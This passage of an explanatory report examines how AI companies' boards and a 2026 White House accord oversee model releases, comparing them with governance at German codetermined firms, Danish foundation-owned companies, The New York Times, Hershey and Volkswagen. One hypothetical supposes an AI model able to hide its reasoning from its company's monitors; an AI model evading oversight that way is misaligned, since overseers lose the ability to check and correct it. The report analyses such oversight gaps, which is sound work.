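Meta's board has a less direct role than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has a stated right to halt a model release. Meta told shareholders in its 2026 proxy statement that directors had overseen frontier model development, and that a risk and strategy committee formed in 2025 looks at the company's main strategic risks. The committee's members in April were Charles Songhurst, Marc Andreessen, John Arnold and Dana White. Meta counts all four as independent but does not describe them as approving releases.

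In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center assesses what the models can do and how secure they are. It may find a danger that the company's own staff missed, but the assessment doesn't give it the power to block a release.

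### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to give their boards a formal role in AI safety. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

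The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
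3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The company selects the people at every layer, either directly or through its board. Managers choose the internal team, and the board chooses the committee from among its own members. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own evaluator and agree on what the evaluator will examine.

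The committee's independence will therefore vary by company. Zuckerberg's votes elect every member of Meta's board, and Musk's votes do the same at SpaceX, where some directors also have a great deal of money in the company. One of them, Antonio Gracias, manages funds that held about 503 million SpaceX shares at the time of the listing, worth roughly $68 billion at $135 each. A director like that may be independent of management and still lose a lot of money if a delayed model hurts the share price. The clause on the committee does not define "independent", so a company could reasonably include him.

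Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected at least one of the committee's two members. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI may have to argue that a parent's committee counts. Google faces a similar question because its independent directors sit on the board of its parent, Alphabet.

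The accord also doesn't give a committee the power to stop a release. The committee's job is to receive reports and see that the company fixes problems. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can hide its reasoning from the company's monitors, and managers say they will improve the monitors after release. The committee could insist on waiting, but the accord does not require managers to obey.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Nobody can enforce it in court as a law, because a president cannot create new legal duties for companies by signing a joint statement with their executives. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump described it as "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

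The promise could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company told investors or customers that an independent committee oversaw its models when none existed, they or a regulator might accuse it of deception. That gives companies a reason to set up the committee, but much less reason to give it any power.

### Delays without an independent board

In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta, too, had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Little is known about who made the decision or what the company's tests had found. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present it as evidence that companies can restrain themselves. Outsiders also can't easily tell an unsafe model from one that is not ready.

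In January 2020, Google described a chatbot called Meena, which it thought could hold better conversations than any other at the time. It did not release a public demonstration, saying that it was still weighing the risks, including safety and bias.

Neither company needed an independent board to be cautious. A harmful model can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, all of which cost the owner money. Founder control may also make a delay easier to accept. This is also the argument for Anthropic's founders' share, and Meta makes a similar argument for its dual-class stock, which it says lets the board and managers focus on the long term.

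The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that their unusual boards made a difference. They would be stronger evidence if companies under one owner hardly ever paused, but Meta's delay of Muse is evidence against that. That single delay doesn't show that Meta is as careful as OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody has a full count of the risky models each company considered releasing, so nobody can compare how often each one held back.

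We would learn more from a case in which a company's managers wanted to release a model and an independent body stopped them. At Meta or SpaceX, directors could do this only until the controlling shareholder replaced them. The two delays that OpenAI's SSC formally requested come closest, although according to Zico Kolter they met no resistance.

Such a body might have mattered later, when Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The risks Google had cited in 2020 remained, but the commercial cost of waiting had risen sharply. Google may have been right to go ahead, since its engineers had had three years to improve the technology. But the executives who judged whether it was safe enough were also responsible for catching up with OpenAI, and no independent committee could make them wait.

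## What divided appointment has done in older companies and foundations

Some older companies and foundations have divided the power to appoint directors for long enough to show whether dividing it changes what a board decides. German employees have elected part of their companies' boards since the early 1950s. In Denmark, charitable foundations control some of the largest companies. A family trust elects most directors of The New York Times Company, and a trust for a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

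| Organisation | Who names the directors |
| --- | --- |
| German companies with 501 to 2,000 employees | Shareholders, two-thirds; employees, one-third |
| German companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half each; the chair, usually a shareholder representative, breaks ties |
| Danish foundation-owned companies | The foundation, through its votes; employees can elect a minority |
| The New York Times Company | The family trust and a few other holders of its special shares, about 70%; public shareholders, about 30% |
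| Hershey in 2002 | The school's trust, which had about 77% of the votes |
| Volkswagen (20 seats) | Employees, ten; the state of Lower Saxony, two; other shareholders, eight |

### German boards with employee directors

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints, pays and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. Employees elect some of the supervisory board's members under a system called codetermination.

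The effect of these directors is hard to measure because companies with and without them usually differ in size. A 1994 reform made a fairer comparison possible. Until then, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the seats. In a last-minute compromise between the parties, parliament abolished the rule for smaller corporations that registered on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for existing ones. Two similar companies that registered a few weeks apart could therefore have permanently different boards.

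*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared 229 stock corporations that incorporated within two years of the cut-off. It also compared older and younger firms among about 12,600 limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check whether age groups differed for some other reason. The reform changed who sat on boards. Among small listed corporations, employees held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

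Employee directors made hardly any difference to wages, where their influence might have been most obvious. After adjusting for the kinds of workers each company employed, the researchers estimated that companies with employee directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more, too little to distinguish from zero. Their main comparisons rule out an effect above about 4%. By contrast, union members in the United States typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar workers, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026).

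The study also tested a prediction that employee directors would discourage investment. Suppose a company could buy a machine for €100,000 that would bring in €120,000 and then be worthless. Once the company has paid for the machine, powerful workers can demand a share of what it earns. If the owners expect to give up a quarter of the €120,000, they will be left with €90,000, which is less than the machine cost, so they won't buy it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In 1979, Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would shrink a country's capital stock in much this way.

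Jäger and colleagues found no sign of it. They estimated that fixed assets per worker were 56% to 80% higher at companies with employee directors, but these estimates are very imprecise, and the lowest is compatible with no difference. They also could not detect an effect on profits, but they had no data on dividends.

The evidence on outsourcing is weaker. The first version of the paper by Jäger and colleagues reported that companies with employee directors produced in-house a larger share of what they sold, by about 16 percentage points, which suggests that they outsourced less. The effect was closer to zero in the revised paper, which used a smaller sample covering fewer years. The first version also found that employee seats raised the proportion of women on supervisory boards by 15 percentage points. Letting employees appoint directors therefore changed who sat on the board without measurably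 changing staff pay.

Jäger and Schoefer report similar results from Finland and France, and offer three explanations. Employee directors are nearly always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. Unions and labour law already deal with many of the problems employee directors might otherwise raise. Supervisory boards also don't set wages directly, and employee directors owe their duty to the company, as directors do in Delaware.

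The first explanation matters most for AI companies. Holding a third of the seats is closer to the position of Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano than to that of Anthropic's Trust. Kolter and Christiano hold two of the eleven seats on the OpenAI Foundation's board without also sitting on the company's, while the Trust has the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The German results are a reason to doubt that a minority of directors can change much by voting, but they provide little evidence about an appointer with a majority and no direct evidence about safety.

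### Danish companies that foundations control

A Danish industrial foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners and controls a business. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation each hold about three-quarters of the votes in their company but less than a third of its shares. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in Denmark, about 400 of which are economically significant as owners of companies.

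The boards of these foundations typically choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewery, is an exception. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set it up in 1876, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects its directors from among the academy's own members.

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than others among Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992. Economic theory gives reasons to expect them to do badly, since nobody at the top gets richer when the company does well. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen find it striking that so many successful companies have long been under the complete control of a self-appointing board.

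Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies.

Much of that gap could come from when foundations acquire companies. A founder typically hands over a business only once it is mature, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so businesses that fail early never become foundation-owned. To account for this, Thomsen and colleagues also compared only companies that had reached the age of 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison is fairer, but founders may still choose foundations for companies that were already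 stable.

The same study suggests that foundations are patient owners. Their companies relied less on debt, with equity 11 percentage points higher as a share of assets. Each year they also lost about seven fewer senior managers per 100 companies than similar firms did. That difference disappeared after a loss-making year, so foundation boards seem to leave managers alone while a company is doing well and act when it isn't.

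Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research behind the survival figures. The original article did not mention this, but *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed it a year later. The Carlsberg Foundation has also funded research on foundations like itself, as its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes. Such funding doesn't make the survival figures wrong, but it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the work.

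Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* found that foundation-owned Danish companies performed better where "managerial distance" was greater, meaning roughly that the foundation's board was further removed from the people who manage the company. This finding is awkward for OpenAI. The study covered 121 companies between 2003 and 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a distant board sees information and decisions much as an outside owner would, and judges them accordingly.

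OpenAI argues the opposite, saying that having nine people on both its boards keeps the Foundation well informed. The Danish result is only a correlation, and it concerns economic performance. Still, it counts against the idea that a foundation has to share directors with a company to oversee it well.

Novo Nordisk's foundation has recently become more closely involved in the company. In 2025, the company was losing ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the company's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to. Lund and six other directors stepped down. In November, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run Novo Nordisk, to chair the company as well. An appointer with enough votes can evidently replace most of a board within weeks. The foundation acted for commercial reasons, though,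 and wanted the company to succeed much as any other shareholder would.

The Danish studies offer limited evidence about AI companies because they measure survival and financial results, which both matter to a foundation that wants its company to last. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned companies are more labour-intensive than comparable firms, which may reflect priorities other than profit. But none of this research tests whether a foundation would keep a profitable product off the market because it might harm strangers.

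### The New York Times

Adolph Ochs bought control of *The New York Times* in 1896, and his descendants still have it. The company's Class A shares trade on the stock exchange and elect about 30% of the directors. A family trust owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which elect the rest.

The trust's main purpose is to keep the newspaper independent and devoted to the public welfare. Its trustees must vote against any deal that would end their control, however high the offer, unless they conclude that the deal would serve this purpose better.

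Investors challenged the arrangement when newspaper advertising began to collapse. A fund manager at Morgan Stanley, which owned about 7% of the Class A shares, campaigned to end the two-class system. At the annual meeting in April 2007, Class A holders withheld about 42% of their votes from the directors they elect. That would have been a serious warning to the whole board at a company with one class of share, but here the family kept its majority of seats. Morgan Stanley sold its shares that autumn.

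Two hedge funds then bought almost a fifth of the Class A shares. In 2008 they won two of the board's 15 seats, which let them take part in its decisions but gave them no prospect of controlling it.

The financial crisis threatened the New York Times Company more than any shareholder did. In early 2009, the company stopped paying dividends, borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14% interest, and raised another $225 million by selling part of its headquarters and renting it back. It also cut newsroom jobs. The family gave up its dividend income, but its trust kept control of the company. Two years later, the paper started charging online readers, and subscriptions eventually replaced much of the lost advertising revenue.

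The Bancroft family faced a similar choice at Dow Jones, which published *The Wall Street Journal*. They had about 64% of the votes, so nobody could buy the company without them. In 2007, Rupert Murdoch offered $60 a share when the price had been about $36. The Bancrofts held their shares through many separate trusts and disagreed about what to do, but enough of them accepted for Murdoch to buy the company.

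Both families had special voting shares, so the shares alone do not explain why one paper stayed independent. The Ochs-Sulzberger family had put its votes into a single trust with written instructions about selling. It had also not received an offer like Murdoch's, so nobody knows whether the family would have kept to those instructions. Family members also worked at the paper, and one of them ran it, so they had more than a legal duty to it. Anthropic's trustees have a written purpose too, but they are part-time outsiders who serve one-year terms.

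### Hershey's attempted sale

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphaned boys in 1909, and he later gave its trust most of his fortune. In 2002, the trust owned about 31% of the shares in Hershey's chocolate company and had 77% of the votes. The school had become very rich, and more than half of its endowment was in that company.

The trust's board decided to sell. Spreading the money across many investments would protect the school if people bought less chocolate, and trustees normally have a duty to diversify. When the news came out in July, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30.

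People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, were horrified because a new owner might close factories there. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general and a candidate for governor, went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community as well as the trust. In early September, a judge temporarily barred the trust from agreeing to a sale. On 17 September, the trust's board voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, and abandoned the sale. An appeals court upheld the judge's order the next day.

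Pennsylvania's legislature then passed a law requiring trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company. Most members of the trust's board left within months.

Whether Fisher protected the trust's purpose is debatable. The purpose was to educate poor children, and the sale would have given the school more money with less risk. Two law professors, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, later estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. But Milton Hershey had built the town, the company and the school together, and it is reasonable to think he wanted them to stay together. Fisher was also running for governor, which gave him an obvious reason to side with thousands of local voters over a trust.

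The case shows that a public official can, within weeks, stop a nonprofit from giving up its power to appoint a board, but that the official may be defending something other than the nonprofit's stated purpose. If the OpenAI Foundation tried to sell its controlling rights, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court as Fisher did. They might be trying to protect humanity from unsafe AI, or to protect jobs and tax revenue in their own states, and their court filings could look much the same either way.

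Hershey's trustees wanted to sell their controlling stake because it was also the school's money. The OpenAI Foundation is in the same position, with almost all its wealth in OpenAI shares. The trustees of Anthropic's Trust will never have to choose between keeping control and funding a good cause, because the Trust's single share pays nothing and they cannot sell it.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's employees elect ten of its 20 supervisory directors. The company's charter (its articles of association) lets Lower Saxony, the German state where it is based, appoint two more as long as the state owns at least 15% of the voting shares. The Porsche and Piëch families own most of the voting shares through a holding company, but employees and the state together choose 12 of the 20 directors.

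A law written for Volkswagen requires two-thirds of the supervisory board, or 14 members, to approve building or moving a factory, so the ten employee directors can block a move on their own. In 2024, Volkswagen's managers considered closing at least three German factories. After strikes and months of talks, they agreed in December to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without closing any plant immediately. The strikes probably mattered as much as the board seats, but managers also knew they could not win a vote without the employees or the state.

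This power did not prevent the emissions scandal. From 2006, Volkswagen engineers developed software that detected when a diesel car was being officially tested and reduced its pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads and measured up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, US regulators accused the company of cheating, and it admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned within days. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

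Critics partly blame the diesel scandal on the composition of Volkswagen's board. They say employee directors wanted to protect jobs, Lower Saxony wanted jobs and tax revenue, and the families wanted growth, so nobody had much reason to ask how the diesels passed their tests. Lower Saxony's duty to supervise the company also conflicted with its duty to answer to the public. Its premier, Stephan Weil, sat on the board, and in October 2015 he let Volkswagen review a draft of his speech about the scandal, which he said was only to check the facts.

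However, no court has found that the directors chosen by Volkswagen's employees or by the state knew about the software. Engineers and managers hid it from regulators, and any supervisory board depends on managers for most of its information. Fiat Chrysler, whose employees elected no directors, also faced US claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions tests, and agreed in 2019 to pay about $800 million to settle them. The Volkswagen scandal therefore doesn't show that dividing the board caused the cheating or made it more likely.

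The Volkswagen case shows that directors with different appointers won't necessarily catch what others miss. Its directors represented three quite different groups, but all three gained from selling more cars, and no director represented the people who breathed the exhaust.

Anthropic's Trust is supposed to fill that gap by choosing directors on the public's behalf. But those directors receive most of their basic pay in stock, so they too benefit when the company sells more.

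### What kept boards to a purpose, and which AI companies have it

No single feature explains why some of these boards stuck to a purpose, but a few recur.

One is a source of information that managers do not control. At the *Times*, members of the controlling family work inside the business. At Volkswagen, the decisive evidence came from university researchers with testing equipment. OpenAI similarly has four outside evaluators, though the company largely sets the terms of their work. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access, and its trustees can request information.

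AI companies are weakest on steady funding. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits only companies with enough equity and cash flow to pay for much of their own growth. Novo Nordisk can fund itself by selling medicine, and Carlsberg by selling beer. The *Times* could barely fund itself in 2009, and its independence then depended on a lender that charged high interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so neither could pause for long without upsetting someone it owes money to. Alphabet and Meta can fund AI from advertising, but no independent body appoints their directors.

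The clearest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general, while Anthropic's Trust has only private enforcers. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) includes government supervision in its account of how foundation-owned companies work. In Denmark a public authority has this job, and in Pennsylvania the attorney general had it. The trust at the *Times*, like Anthropic's, has no public enforcer, but family members who benefit from it can sue its trustees.

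Appointers also need enough votes, or a veto over the decision they care about. German employees with a third of the board seats had no measurable effect on wages, while Volkswagen's employees, with half the seats and a veto over moving factories, had far more say over jobs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar veto because it can halt a release. Anthropic's Trust depends instead on keeping all four of its seats filled.

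The last condition is the hardest to copy. Most of these purposes were good for business, at least in the long run. A brewery that lasts for a century makes money for its foundation, and many readers pay for a newspaper because they trust it. Safety sometimes works this way too, since customers avoid a model that leaks their data. But a company can also profit from a model whose main dangers fall on people who never buy it, and then the appointer has to accept a loss for the sake of outsiders. Hershey comes closest to this, because the trust gave up a very good price and the town kept its factories, though it took a court order to make that happen.
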